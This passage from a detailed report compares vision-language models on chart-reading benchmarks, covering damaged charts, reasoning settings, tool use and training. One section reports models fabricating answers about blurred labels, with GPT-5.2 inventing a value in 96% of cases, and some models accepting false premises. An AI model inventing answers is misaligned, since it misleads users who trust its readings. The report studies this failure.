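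The 57.9% does not measure the share of questions the models understood, because some of the original answers were lucky and a model is unlikely to stay lucky across ten new charts. When the models had answered an original CharXiv question correctly, they got only 72.6% of its new versions right, even though their overall accuracy had gone up.

### Redrawn and damaged charts

A model's score can change when the same data are drawn in a different style. In Jiang and colleagues' sample of CharXiv charts, GPT-4.1 mini scored 41.2% on the originals and 62.2% on the redrawn versions. The researchers suspect that higher resolution and less clutter made the redrawn charts easier to read.

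In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) isolated the effect of style by drawing each of 1,050 data sets in eight styles and asking three small open models the same question about all eight versions. On 59% to 73% of the data sets, a model gave at least two different answers, although this count may include small differences between numerical estimates.

The plotting library had by far the largest effect on how often answers conflicted. Two charts from different libraries produced conflicting answers about 10 percentage points more often than two charts from the same library. Bar labels added about 4 points, and most other features, such as the colour palette and font, had no measurable effect. A benchmark whose charts all come from one library may therefore be a poor guide to performance on charts from another. The charts were synthetic and the models date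 from 2024 and early 2025, so the effect may be smaller in current frontier models.

Photocopying, poor photographs and compression also change how a chart looks. In *CHAOS*, Moured, Chen and colleagues (2025) damaged ChartQA charts in ten ways, including blur, warping, fading and speckle. They used a study with 42 people to set three levels of each type of damage. At the easy level, at least 90% of participants could still answer a question about the chart. The middle level was the one at which the largest number of participants succeeded, and the hard level was the most severe at which anybody did.

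| Model | Undamaged | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.8% | 85.5% | 75.2% | 49.9% |
| InternVL2-8B | 85.1% | 81.0% | 67.8% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 69.9% | 62.4% | 45.5% |
| ChartInstruct | 66.6% | 38.4% | 27.4% | 16.6% |

In Moured and colleagues' results, damage at the easy level lowered the scores of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o by only 2.3 and 2.6 points, although they write that even this level lowers scores by at least 4%. Light damage was a serious problem for ChartInstruct, a model trained specifically on charts, but only a minor one for the general models. Low scores at the hard level do not show that models are worse than people, because most people could not read those charts either.

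The study also combines the results into a single robustness score. If c is the accuracy on undamaged charts and a the accuracy at one level of damage, the score for that level is

1 − (1 − a)/((a/c)² + 1/c)

and the final score is the average over the levels. Moured and colleagues say that a model that fails completely on damaged charts gets zero, but the formula gives it 1 − c. A model with 30% accuracy on undamaged charts and 0% on damaged ones would score 0.70. The plain accuracies are easier to interpret and less misleading.

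### Missing and misleading information

A model should admit when it can't find an answer, but most benchmarks don't reward this. In Chartography, a response that the question is unanswerable counts as wrong unless that is also the reference answer. A model that invents a number instead also scores zero if the number is wrong, but it has a chance of being right.

Oamen and colleagues measured this behaviour separately in August 2026. They blurred one label that nobody could work out from the rest of the figure, then asked about it. In one example the hidden label was "Academic Funding", and GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", a category that did not appear in the figure. GPT-5.2 invented an answer in 96% of such cases and acknowledged the problem in 8% (a response can do both). Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged the problem in 71% of cases, and none of the other six models did so in more than 19%.

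The ordinary scores did not reveal this difference, since GPT-5.2 earned 91.6 out of 100 for its descriptions of undamaged figures and Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 90.2. The wording of the task also mattered. GPT-5.2 mentioned the unreadable part 23% of the time when asked simply to describe the damaged figure, so a direct question seems to have made it more likely to guess.

Refusing every question about a blurred label would be no better, because some labels can be inferred. If the years on an axis run 2019, 2020, a blur and 2022, the missing label is 2021. Oamen and colleagues included such cases. When the models gave an answer to a direct question about one of these labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro was correct 66% of the time and GPT-5.2 was correct 59% of the time.

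They also tested whether the models would accept false information. Some questions referred to a line or category that did not exist, and others gave a value 20% to 30% away from the true one. A model earned a full point for rejecting the error and half a point for hedging. The table gives the average points per question, with captions scored by the share of false claims that the model did not repeat:

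| False information | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Phi-4 Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|
| An element that does not exist | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| A wrong value in the question | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| False claims in the caption | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.05 |

The small open model Phi-4 Multimodal accepted almost anything it was told. When users may misremember a figure or attach the wrong caption, these results matter more than a difference of a few points on CharXiv.

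### Wrong reference answers

A model that reads a chart correctly can also lose points because the reference answer is wrong. Garre and colleagues say this accounts for many of the errors frontier models still make on older benchmarks, but they give no count. Such mistakes arise easily. During the construction of ChartQAPro, a second person answered the questions and initially agreed with the first on only 66.2% of the answers. The two resolved their disagreements by discussion, but a benchmark without such a check would have kept the mistakes.

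HakushoBench gives a rough idea of how much this can matter. If 22 in every 50 of Gemini 3 Pro's answers marked wrong were not clear errors, as in the sample described earlier, its accuracy was closer to 96.6% than to the reported 93.9%. This correction is larger than most gaps between leading models on public CharXiv.

Wrong reference answers also limit how high a model can score by reading charts correctly. If 5% of the answers are wrong, a model that reads every chart perfectly scores about 95%. A model that scores 98% must match some of the wrong answers, either because it misreads those charts in the same way as the people who wrote the answers or because it has memorised the answers. On a benchmark with a known error rate, a score above this limit would be stronger evidence of memorisation than a lower score on new questions of unknown difficulty.

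### How to choose a test

1. Start from the charts the model will have to read. ChartQA can rule out a weak model for charts with printed values, but it no longer separates strong ones. ChartMuseum is better for visual comparisons and Chartography for estimates on specialised charts. Language matters as well. The open model Qwen3.5-397B matched or beat Gemini 3 Pro on ChartQA, but it scored 85.8% on the Japanese charts and tables of HakushoBench, 8 points lower than Gemini.

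2. Find a recent score for the exact model and settings, and use the result for the relevant type of question if there is one. On Chartography, GPT-5.4 scored 14.1% or 29.6% depending on its reasoning setting.

3. Work out how large a difference has to be before it means anything. For a score p (as a fraction) on n questions, the margin in percentage points is roughly 196 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 70%, that is 9 points with 100 questions and 3 points with 1,000.

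4. Collect 50 to 100 unpublished charts from the intended work. Someone who reads such charts regularly should write the questions and set the accepted ranges before seeing any responses, and a second person should answer the questions independently.

5. Add some charts with a necessary label removed and some questions with a false premise. Count invented answers separately from admissions of uncertainty, since an ordinary accuracy score treats them alike.

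6. Read the responses marked wrong, and correct the reference answers where the model was right. With 100 questions, five faulty answers can cost a model more than the difference between it and its closest competitor.

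## How more reasoning, tools and training change the results

GPT-5.4's score on Chartography doubled at a higher reasoning setting. Developers can also give a model tools, have it turn the chart into a table first, or train it further. These remedies act on different steps, so how much each one helps depends on which steps the model gets wrong.

### More reasoning

Many commercial models let users choose how much the model reasons before answering. More reasoning mainly helps with calculating and comparing, but it can also reveal a misreading when the values have to be consistent, such as shares that must total 100%. If a model reads the slices of a pie chart as 31%, 27%, 26% and 24%, they add up to 108%, so at least one reading is wrong.

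Garre and colleagues ran 12 models on Chartography at both their default setting and a higher one, without tools. The table gives the percentage of attempts that were correct:

| Model | Change in points | Default | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +15.5 | 14.1 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +10.0 | 21.4 | 31.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +7.4 | 26.6 | 34.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +5.5 | 39.5 | 45.0 |
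| Claude Fable 5 | +5.3 | 29.5 | 34.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +4.6 | 11.3 | 15.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +4.4 | 12.2 | 16.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +2.9 | 13.6 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.5 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | +1.2 | 11.7 | 12.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +0.8 | 23.6 | 24.4 |
| Grok 4.5 | −0.6 | 17.3 | 16.7 |

Eleven of the 12 models improved, and the median change was 4.5 points. The last three differences are small enough to be chance variation between attempts, so the evidence for a gain is solid only for the other nine models.

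Garre and colleagues interpret the uneven gains as a sign that perception often limits the score, since more reasoning cannot correct a misread chart. That is plausible, but reasoning settings are not comparable across companies. A model that already reasons at length by default has less to gain from a higher setting, whatever its main weakness.

More direct evidence comes from the failed attempts described earlier, in which models elaborated on a misread value instead of rereading the chart. A model that reads B's 2024 bar as 44 instead of 42 will name A as the fastest-growing product however often it repeats the division.

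In principle, a model can re-examine a chart without tools, because the image vectors stay available to the language model while it reasons. It may then extract something it missed the first time. But the vectors don't change, so more reasoning can't recover a detail that the encoder discarded.

Long reasoning is also expensive. Garre and colleagues found that raising the score from about 40% to 45% made each attempt cost several times as much. Some models at their maximum setting generated 20,000 to 30,000 tokens or more per attempt and still scored lower than cheaper models. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 35.9% at a fraction of the cost of most competitors.

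### How a model can measure a bar with tools

A model with a cropping tool and code execution can work on the image file itself. On the A/B/C chart, it could proceed like this:

1. Crop and enlarge the legend, read the two years, and use code to get the exact colour of each sample.
2. Crop the vertical axis, read the tick labels, and use code to find the row of pixels at which each tick lies. Zero is at row 400 and 80 is at row 0, so one unit is 5 pixels.
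3. Pick a column of pixels through the middle of B's 2024 bar. Search downwards from the top of the plot for the first pixel that matches the 2024 colour, which is at row 190.
4. Convert the row into a value: (400 − 190)/5 = 42. Do the same for the other five bars.
5. Calculate the three growth rates from the unrounded values and compare them.

This is accurate enough to answer the question. Even if the code misplaced the ends of all of A's and B's bars by one pixel in the least favourable directions, the calculated growth would be 28.9% for A and 32.2% for B, so B's would still be higher.

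Cropping mainly helps models find and match marks and read small text. Enlarging a crop spreads a thin line over more image patches, and cropping from the original file also restores detail lost in resizing. Code helps with reading values and arithmetic. It also bypasses the vision encoder, because the program reads the pixels directly and returns the pixel row number as text.

The model still has to choose what to measure and interpret the measurement correctly. Suppose the axis started at 20 instead of zero, and the model calculated growth from the bars' pixel heights. B's bars would be 22 and 36 units tall, so the model would report growth of 63.6% despite measuring both bars perfectly.

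Searching by colour works on flat, solid bars, but hatching, colour gradients, overlapping marks or a photograph of a printed page can make a simple search fail. A close-up crop of B's bars leaves out the legend and the axis, so the model has to carry that information over from other crops.

### Chartography with and without tools

In the system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, Anthropic reported Chartography scores with and without tools. The models worked at maximum effort in both conditions. With tools, they had image cropping and an isolated computing environment that held the image file and standard software libraries. Anthropic repeated the comparison in September for Claude Fable 5.1. Each score is an average over five runs:

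| Model | Without tools | With tools | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.0% | 75.0% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% | 76% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% | 76% |

Tools had a far larger effect than extra reasoning. They added 48 points to Claude Fable 5's score, whereas the higher reasoning setting added about 5 in Garre and colleagues' test. Tools also narrowed the gap between the best and worst models in the table from 26 points to 11.

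Memorisation probably doesn't explain the gap, since a model that had memorised an answer could give it with or without tools. The no-tools scores are within about 2 points of those Garre and colleagues reported for the same models, so Anthropic's version of the test seems close to the original.

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 scored much higher with tools and reasoning than with reasoning alone, at the same or lower cost. A model that measures a bar with a few lines of code can avoid thousands of tokens of reasoning about where it ends.

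The scores with tools are not comparable to those on the public leaderboard, because Chartography's rules forbid tools. Garre and colleagues encourage developers to report scores both with and without them. For someone choosing a model, the relevant score is the one that matches the intended use. A chat assistant that receives a pasted image and cannot run code will score closer to the figures in the left column.

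Tools helped much less on GDP.pdf, a benchmark of 100 professional tasks based on PDF documents. Its score is the share of grading criteria that a response meets. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5 rose from 83.4% to 85.5% with tools and Claude Fable 5 from 82.7% to 87.1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 85.4% to 85.1%. The tasks include interpreting dosage tables, finding clauses in exhibits and reconciling figures across quarterly filings. Most of that information is printed, so there is probably less for code to measure.

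The benefit of cropping also depends on who chooses the crop. In the contour-plot experiment, the researchers chose it, and cropping removed nearly all of GPT-6.1 Sol's errors. In Sci-MMR, the models had to choose their own crops, which helps little when a model has overlooked the relevant panel, and the gain was much smaller.

### What the gains imply about the remaining errors

Claude Opus 5 failed 70% of its attempts without tools and 17% with them, on the same questions. The cropping tool and standard software libraries would not have given the model engineering, medical or financial knowledge it lacked, such as the rule for a riprap apron. Missing knowledge of this kind can therefore explain failure in at most about 17% of attempts, and probably less, since some of the failures with tools are likely to be misreadings too.

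Better reading may not explain the whole gain, because code also prevents arithmetic slips and working in stages gives a model more chances to notice a mistake. Anthropic provided cropping and code together, so the results do not show how much each contributed. Testing the models with only a calculator, then with only a cropping tool, would help separate the effects. Since studies of wrong answers found few purely arithmetic errors in strong models, most of the gain probably came from finding, matching and reading the marks more accurately.

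The results also don't show whether the encoder or the language model caused the errors. A crop gives the encoder a larger picture of the same marks, which would help if it had blurred them the first time. A crop also removes clutter, which would help if the encoder had recorded the marks but the language model had failed to pick them out. Measuring in code avoids both problems, so an improvement from it doesn't identify the cause either.

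### When more inspection does not help

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that using tools more would improve results further. It tests models on 161 questions about scientific images, not all of them charts, and gives every model code execution and image inspection tools. Each model attempts each question three times and gets credit only if all three answers are correct.

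In November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.06 per question, about a thirtieth as much as Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 61%.

One question shows how a long inspection can fail. The image shows a gel that separates proteins by weight, with reference weights along the side that work like a logarithmic axis. The model has to find protein spot 22 and estimate its weight range, which is 40 to 50 kilodaltons (kDa, a unit of molecular weight). The spot is faint, and an arrow connects it to the printed number "22" slightly above it.

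| Model | Turns | What it did | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | Enlarged the image four times and looked at it | 40–50 kDa |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18 | Measured the reference bands, drew guide lines, raised the contrast and interpolated | 40–50 kDa |
| Grok 4.7 | 27 | Drew grids and guide lines and viewed 20 images | 50–70 kDa |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the centre of the printed number at about 53 kDa and the centre of the spot at 48.7 kDa. They are only 13 pixels apart, but on opposite sides of the 50 kDa line. Grok 4.7 circled the number and the tip of the arrow in its final view and cited them in its answer. Artificial Analysis suggests that it placed the protein by this annotation instead of by the spot, which probably explains its error.

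This is a matching error, and the extra guide lines could not correct it because they only located the wrong object more precisely. Models made a similar error on the contour plots, where they compared the wrong printed number. Checking which object the arrow points to would have been more useful than measuring the height again.

Models can also be inconsistent even with tools. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three-quarters of the questions at least once in three attempts, but Kimi K3.1 Pro got all three attempts right on only 45%, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra. A person who asks once can't tell whether the answer came from a reliable method or a crop that happened to work.

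Every model in VIALS-AA had tools, so the benchmark does not measure whether tools help. Artificial Analysis found that more intelligent models tend to make fewer tool calls, but this does not show that extra inspection is wasted for any particular model. More intelligent models may make fewer calls because they extract more information from the first look, so a weaker model might do even worse if it inspected less. Limiting the number of calls for a single model and comparing its scores at each limit would test this.

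### Converting the chart into a table

Before language models could accept images as input, a natural approach was to turn the chart into text. This is called chart-to-table conversion, or derendering when the output may also be code. Garre and colleagues name ChartOCR (2021), DePlot (2023) and MatCha (2023) as examples.

DePlot splits the work between two models. The first translates the chart into a table, and a language model then answers the question from the table, given one worked example. On the A/B/C chart, the first model would write out the six sales figures with their products and years, and the second would calculate the growth rates without receiving the image. MatCha instead uses derendering and mathematical reasoning to train a model that handles images and text.

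Converting a chart to a table first lets a strong language model do the calculation even if it has no vision, and a person can compare the table with the chart before trusting the answer. Conversion helps with calculating and combining evidence because language models handle values in a table well.

Writing the chart out as a table first does not make the readings more accurate. If the first model writes 44 for B's 2024 sales, the second cannot detect the mistake because it does not receive the image. In He and colleagues' test on charts without printed values, Gemini 2.5 Flash was about as inaccurate when it wrote out the whole table as when it gave one value at a time. ChartAB's two-stage method likewise helped on bar and line charts but not on the types that the model could hardly read.

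A table also omits anything that doesn't fit in its columns. A table of the A/B/C chart would normally leave out the bars' colours, so a model couldn't use it to answer a question about the darker bars. If an asterisk marked a provisional figure, the converter would have to preserve that detail without access to the question.

Continuous curves lose more information when they are converted to tables. A Kaplan–Meier curve shows the share of patients still alive over time and falls in steps. Suppose a converter records the curve every 10 months, with 62% alive at 10 months and 41% at 20. Interpolating between these values gives a median survival, the time by which half the patients have died, of 15.7 months. But if the curve dropped from 58% to 49% at month 12, the median is 12 months. A table with more frequent readings would preserve the step, but it would be longer, and the converter would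 have more values to get right.

Garre and colleagues consider conversion neither necessary nor sufficient for answering Chartography's questions, because the answer can depend on the shape of contours, the intersection of curves, projected surfaces or the conventions of a chart type. A result from FUGU supports this view. On crowded scatter plots, models judged the overall pattern less accurately when they also received the true coordinates.

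Measuring with code avoids part of this problem, because the model can decide what to extract after reading the question and return to the image if the result looks wrong. For an ordinary bar chart, the two methods may produce the same six numbers. For the survival curve, a model with tools can look for the exact point where the line crosses 50%.

### Training on charts

Training can in principle improve any step, but it usually improves the skills needed for the training examples. Fine-tuning in FUGU raised scores much more on some tasks than on others, and some of the apparent gain in ChartProbe probably came from learning to answer briefly.

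In *CharTool*, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to use cropping and code on charts. The model first learned basic tool use from examples, through supervised fine-tuning. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries its own solutions and training strengthens the successful ones. This second stage refined when the model called a tool and how it reasoned over several steps. Benchmark scores rose consistently with each stage.

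The trained model adjusted its choice of tool to the task. It mostly cropped images on benchmarks with complex layouts, such as CharXiv, and relied more on code for mathematical questions with simpler images. Code made up between 13% and 80% of its tool calls, depending on the benchmark. This pattern is sensible, but it doesn't establish that the model picked the best tool for each question. The higher scores after training also don't show how much of the improvement came from better use of tools and how much from more practice at reasoning.

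ChartNet is a million-scale data set of charts generated from code, so the correct values are known without anyone having to read them off the image. Kondic and colleagues use it to train and test models on rewriting a chart as code, extracting its data, summarising it, and answering questions with written reasoning.

They score whether the code runs, whether it plots the right values, how closely it resembles the original code, and how similar the resulting image looks. The separate score for values matters because if a model redrew the A/B/C chart with B's 2024 bar at 44 instead of 42, the picture would differ only in a strip 10 pixels high, but the answer to the growth question would change.

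Each model in this comparison trained only on the part of ChartNet that matched its test. Models tested on redrawing charts, for example, trained only on examples of charts and code. The comparison can show whether training on each part improves the matching task, but not whether learning to redraw charts also makes a model better at answering questions about them. Charts drawn by code are also cleaner than many published ones, and in the earlier experiment with eight drawing styles, answers could change with the plotting library.

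*See Less, See Right*, from December 2025, tries to make models depend on the right part of the image by training them on pairs of altered images. One image in each pair keeps the evidence for the answer, and the other removes it. For the question about products A, B and C, the first version would keep the bars, labels, axis and legend, and the second would erase the bars. A model that reads the chart should give its original answer for the first version but be unable to do so for the second. Giving the same answer to both would reveal that a model is guessing from the surrounding text.

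This kind of training is meant more to reduce shortcuts and missed evidence than to improve precision. A model can learn that the answer depends on the bars without learning to tell 42 from 44. The training also requires a person or program to identify the evidence for each question. That is easy when code drew the chart and can redraw it without a particular bar, but much harder for a scanned figure.

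The rise in frontier models' scores without tools is the clearest sign of what development can achieve. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a score of 73.4% on Chartography without tools for that model, which was released in November 2026. The same page lists 44.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, slightly above the 42.6% in that model's system card, and 64.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, more than twice Claude Opus 5's 29.6%.

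These models differ from their predecessors in many ways, and the Chartography answers have been public since July, so the scores alone are not enough to identify the cause of the gain. But Claude Fable 5.2 without tools scores almost as high as Claude Opus 4.8 did with tools. If the gain carries over to new charts, the newest models can read without code much of what their predecessors needed code to read.

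## Whether charts are harder than photographs

The same model's scores can make charts look much easier than other images or much harder, depending on the tests. Two tests from late 2026 include many questions about everyday scenes. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected questions that most people find simple, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, ask about things that a scene implies, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. The table sets GPT-6 Astra's scores on their image questions beside its scores on two chart tests:

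| Test | Images | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CharXiv, public questions | Charts from scientific papers | 95.8% |
| Chartography | Professional charts | 71.0% |
| Humanity's First Exam | Mostly AI-generated pictures, with some photographs, diagrams and charts | At least 94% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | Everyday scenes | 55.6% |

The third figure is a lower limit. GPT-6 Astra got 96.8% of all 544 questions right. Even if all its errors were on the 316 questions with images, it got at least 94% of those right.

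CharXiv minus Humanity's Sixth Sense makes charts look 40 points easier. Chartography minus Humanity's First Exam makes them look at least 23 points harder.

### Why the scores cannot be subtracted

Whoever writes a test decides how hard its questions are, and many recent tests keep only questions that some model failed. A low score may therefore reflect how the questions were chosen more than the kind of image.

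Tests also differ in how exact an answer must be. One question in *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is how many rings in a picture have the same colour as a marked ring. The answer is 106, and 105 counts as wrong. For a bar with a value of 106, relaxed accuracy would accept any whole number from 101 to 111. This matters because many wrong answers are close. In 40% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

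Lucky guesses raise some scores more than others. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest with a chance g of success, its score is s = k + (1 − k)g, which gives

k = (s − g)/(1 − g)

Suppose a model scores 80% on yes-or-no questions about photographs and 65% on chart questions that it cannot guess. If half of its guesses about the photographs were right, it answered 60% of those questions without guessing and gained the other 20 points by guessing on the remaining 40%. It therefore scored lower on the charts even though it answered more of the chart questions without guessing.

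Finally, "harder" can mean that a model gets fewer answers right or that it falls further behind people. The two can differ because people don't find all tests equally easy. For example, models do badly when asked how many people are in a full stadium, but they don't fall behind people, who can't answer either. GPT-6 Astra scores 95.8% on CharXiv, which is higher than people score on either the descriptive questions (92.1%) or the reasoning questions (80.5%). On the image questions in Humanity's Sixth Sense, people score 94.1% and the model scores 38 points lower.

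### What a fair test would hold constant

A fair test would pair each chart question with a photo question that requires the same operation:

| Operation | Chart | Photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Count | How many bars are there? | How many bottles are on the shelf? |
| Compare | Which of two bars is taller? | Which of two people is taller? |
| Follow | Where does this line end? | Which socket does this cable lead to? |
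| Match to a key | Which product does blue stand for? | Which team is the player in blue on, given a printed list of team colours? |
| Read a value | How high is this bar on the axis? | What temperature does the thermometer show? |

The paired questions would also need the same number of objects at about the same size in pixels, the same margin of error for accepted answers and the same chance of a lucky guess. Each model would use the same settings and tools for charts and photographs. People would answer both sets under the same time limit, and nobody would drop questions because a model had solved them.

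The A/B/C chart could be recreated as a photograph by filling six glass tubes with coloured water to the heights of the six bars and standing them in front of a board marked from 0 to 80. The labels, question and answer (B, 33.3%) would stay the same. The photograph would probably be harder than the chart, because it would have all the chart's difficulties plus reflections, shadows and the angle of the camera.

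That result would show the effect of the image, but not whether chart questions are harder in ordinary use, because few people ask for growth rates from a photograph. Finding that out would require a random sample of the questions people ask about each kind of image.

### The same models on charts and other images

HumanSightBench does not match operations, but it applies one set of rules to charts and other images. A question entered the test only if three people independently answered it correctly within a minute. Su and colleagues then removed questions that models found too easy. A model gets credit if any of three attempts is right. The third column below combines everything except the 475 chart questions, calculated from the overall scores:

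| Model | Charts | All other questions | Counting only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 78.7 | 63.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 67.4 | 63.2 | 22.9 |
| Seed Evolving | 66.1 | 56.9 | 26.0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 56.4 | 44.2 | 15.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8 | 33.5 | 10.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.4 | 42.8 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 27.2 | 33.4 | 8.4 |
| GLM-4.6V | 20.6 | 24.7 | 4.6 |

The five commercial models at the top did better on charts than on the rest, while the three open models did worse. The differences for Qwen 3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 are small enough that they could be due to chance, but the pattern suggests that whether charts are harder depends on the model.

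But the other questions are a poor stand-in for photographs. More than half of them are about reading text in images, and others use patterns or drawings. It is also unclear which models did the screening or how many questions they removed from each category. If the screening removed more easy chart questions than easy counting questions, the table understates how well models read charts compared with how well they count.

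All eight models did far worse at counting than at charts. But some of the counting questions may be harder for people than the rules allow. A person would have to count almost two rings a second, without a mistake, to find 106 rings of one colour among others within a minute.

*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (Sarch, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on two benchmarks each for charts, counting and visual search (finding details in large images). One version, trained on all three kinds of task, scored 77.8% on charts, 74.0% on counting and 54.6% on visual search. Charts again had the highest score, but the chart benchmarks included ChartQA, where printed values make many questions easy.

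### ChartProbe's rendered scenes

Khoshnoodi and Bargal also tested their three models on CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered scenes containing objects such as cubes and spheres. These are not photographs, but they have depth and overlapping objects and no labels or axes. The table gives InternVL3.5-8B's scores before training and after training on all three simple skills, which used only bar charts:

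| Questions | Bars, before | CLEVR, before | Bars, after | CLEVR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 36.8 | 86.1 | 86.6 | 95.8 |
| Grounding | 52.1 | 45.9 | 68.4 | 63.6 |
| Simple reasoning | 53.5 | 13.6 | 69.0 | 90.6 |
| Complex reasoning | 24.0 | 48.0 | 35.6 | 62.6 |

Before training, the model did much worse on CLEVR than on charts in simple reasoning, and much better in perception. Its simple-reasoning score on CLEVR, 13.6, probably reflects how it phrased its answers more than how well it understood the scenes. The questions include whether two objects share a material, which a model can guess correctly half the time. Training the model only on perception questions about bar charts, without showing it any CLEVR scenes, raised the score to 80.1. In one example that Khoshnoodi and Bargal trace, several of an untrained model's answers were marked wrong because of their form, although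 their content was right.

After training only on bar charts, InternVL3.5-8B still did better on CLEVR than on bar charts in three of the four rows. This may not mean that bar charts are harder for it, because the questions differ. Simple reasoning on a bar chart includes calculating totals, averages and percentages, while on CLEVR it means comparing two counts or naming the most common material.

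The results for the other two models are also inconclusive. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B scored higher on CLEVR in all four rows, and LLaVA-1.6 scored lower in three of them.

### Reasons to expect charts to be harder

Questions about charts usually require more exact quantities than questions about photographs do. This difference comes from what people usually ask, and it disappears when someone asks for an exact count of objects in a photograph.

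Arbitrary colour codes are a better argument that charts are harder than photographs, because they are part of the chart itself. GPT-4.1-mini struggled badly with the edited legends in LegendBench, but GPT-5.6 Sol had much less trouble, so this difficulty seems to shrink as models improve.

General knowledge is also of little help with charts that show unfamiliar data, but a careful test can make questions about photographs just as hard to guess. Without the image, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 2.4% of the image questions in Humanity's Sixth Sense, whereas GPT-4o correctly answered 10.8% of CharXiv's reasoning questions without the chart.

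General knowledge can even make text harder for a model to read, when the text differs from what usually appears in that context. Su and colleagues give the example of a jagged speech bubble containing the made-up word "cirto". All four models they show read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", in all three attempts.

The last argument is that training a vision encoder mostly on captioned photographs does little to teach it to record exactly where a bar ends. The original CLIP encoder's weak results on chart captions fit this argument, but further training of the language model made up for much of the weakness. The argument also applies less to newer models whose developers train the encoder together with the language model on a wider mix of images.

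Models also lose detail in images other than charts. Khoshnoodi and Bargal cite earlier work that attributed models' failures on simple visual distinctions to encoders that represent visibly different images almost identically.

### Reasons to expect charts to be easier

Charts usually contain text that a model can read, which helps a great deal. Tang and colleagues found that models did 35% to 55% worse on ChartMuseum's visual questions than on its text questions.

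Most charts also consist of flat shapes with sharp edges on a plain background, whereas objects in a photograph hide one another and look smaller when they are further away. About 16% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined involved something partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over. Marks in a chart can overlap too, but designers generally try to avoid this.

Charts also have the advantage of an axis. Reading a bar chart requires a model to judge length, but the axis has ticks to measure against. To judge whether a car fits into a gap in a photograph, a model has to compare two lengths without a scale. In Humanity's Sixth Sense, misjudged size and fit caused 62% of the failures on questions about whether an action was possible.

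Training data are also easier to make for charts, because a program can draw the charts and calculate the answers, while someone has to check what is in a photograph. Mukherjee and Ren closely link progress on charts to the large question sets that such programs and web collections made possible. Sarch and colleagues had 100,000 chart questions for the second stage of their training, compared with 9,667 for visual search and 7,785 for counting. They drew equally from each kind during training, but developers who don't balance their data this way would give a model far more practice with charts.

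Frontier models' scores partly support these arguments. By July 2026 the best models scored around 90% on CharXiv and 86% on ChartMuseum, but they still failed on other visual questions that people find easy.

For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected such questions from students on a graduate AI course. In October 2025 each student proposed five questions that looked easy but that frontier chatbots had failed. Of the 235 questions in the final set, 18% combine an image with a written answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 83.3% of the text-only questions and 66.9% of those with images correctly. GPT-5.5 scored about 84% and 58.7%. No model scored more than 60% on counting objects in images.

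Those scores come from only about 43 image questions, so their margin of error is roughly 14 points. The students also chose questions because models had answered them incorrectly, so the scores don't measure how often models fail on ordinary pictures.

In Humanity's First Exam, the top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. But each question has three close variants, and when a model had to answer all four versions correctly four times each, the average for those five models fell to 85.8%. Across all 18 models, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The largest causes were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%).

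Only 28 of the 544 questions are about charts, and Kelly and colleagues don't report accuracy on them separately. They do report that extra reasoning raised the consistency score by an average of 5.0 points for charts and 4.9 for colours, compared with 28.5 for text questions with strict constraints. The evidence is weak because there are only seven groups of chart questions, but simple charts seem to be like other visual tasks, in which extra reasoning can't make up for something the model misperceived.

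Humanity's Sixth Sense shows the widest gap between models and people, but it is the least similar to a chart test. It has 522 questions about images and videos. Reviewers rejected questions that could be answered at once from a close-up or that required calculation or specialist knowledge. Those rules exclude most of what chart questions require. Guo and colleagues attribute 53% of the models' failures to perception, 41% to missed inferences about things not shown and 5% to faulty reasoning. So models can fail badly on scenes for reasons that never arise with a bar chart, such as not understanding why someone stopped running after a bus.

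### Whether people and models find the same items hard

Psychologists and visualization researchers have long tested how well people read charts. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) combines five of these tests with a sample of ChartQA to make CHART-6, a set of 851 questions. It compares people's answers with those of eight older models, of which GPT-4V was the best.

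GPT-4V scored 12 points below people on VLAT, a widely used test with 53 questions on 12 kinds of chart, but that difference could be due to chance. It scored 37 points below people on a test built largely around misleading charts.

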